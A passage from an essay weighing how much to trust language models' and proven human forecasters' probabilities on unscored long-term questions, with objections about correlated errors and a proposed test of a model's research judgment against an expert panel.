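The best reason to give a proven forecaster some weight on unscored questions is that the alternatives have no record on them either. A minister who ignores the forecaster's view on pandemic risk this century will rely on an adviser, a newspaper or a hunch instead. Harford recalls that Tetlock began collecting predictions in the 1980s because eminent Cold War experts contradicted one another and nobody could tell which to believe. Experts and language models are both good at sounding plausible, so a record of testable forecasts is useful evidence about either. Even if r is only 0.3, the proven forecaster has a 71% chance of being better than a rival picked at random.

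But the rival is not usually picked at random. People choosing between research proposals can ask experienced researchers, who agreed with one another much more often than any model agreed with them. The proven forecasters have a record of underestimating AI progress, and for questions about the future of AI, that record is more relevant than their general one. The 71% also only compares two forecasters, both of whom may be too inaccurate to justify an expensive decision.

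Mistakes on unscored questions last longer, too. Todd corrected his forecasts of AI benchmarks within months because the results kept proving him wrong. A model that systematically understates the chance of collapse over fifty years will get no such correction. If thousands of officials consult the same few models, they will all make the same mistake and may take their agreement as confirmation.

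These objections apply less to a model's arguments than to its final probability. A model that puts the risk of nuclear war at 4% may cite the number of past near-misses and draw an inference from it. A person can look up the number and criticise the inference, and models can help with the criticism. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* describes a model whose ratings of new philosophical critiques moved closer to experts' after it was trained on expert ratings. It improved mostly at recognising weak critiques, many of them written by models. Part of the improvement remained when the researchers reworded the critiques, so the model had not just learned to recognise a style. Filtering out bad arguments is a limited use, but mistakes in it do fairly little harm and people can check a sample. Harford adds that experts and decision-makers learn from working through a forecast together, and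 they lose that benefit if they only read the final number.

Some questions that seem uncheckable can be checked with enough money and time. A research funder could have a model and a panel of experts each rank a hundred proposals, fund some of those on which they disagree most, and have people who don't know the rankings judge the results two years later. This would test the model's research judgment directly, so the funder wouldn't have to infer it from the model's accuracy on elections and oil prices.
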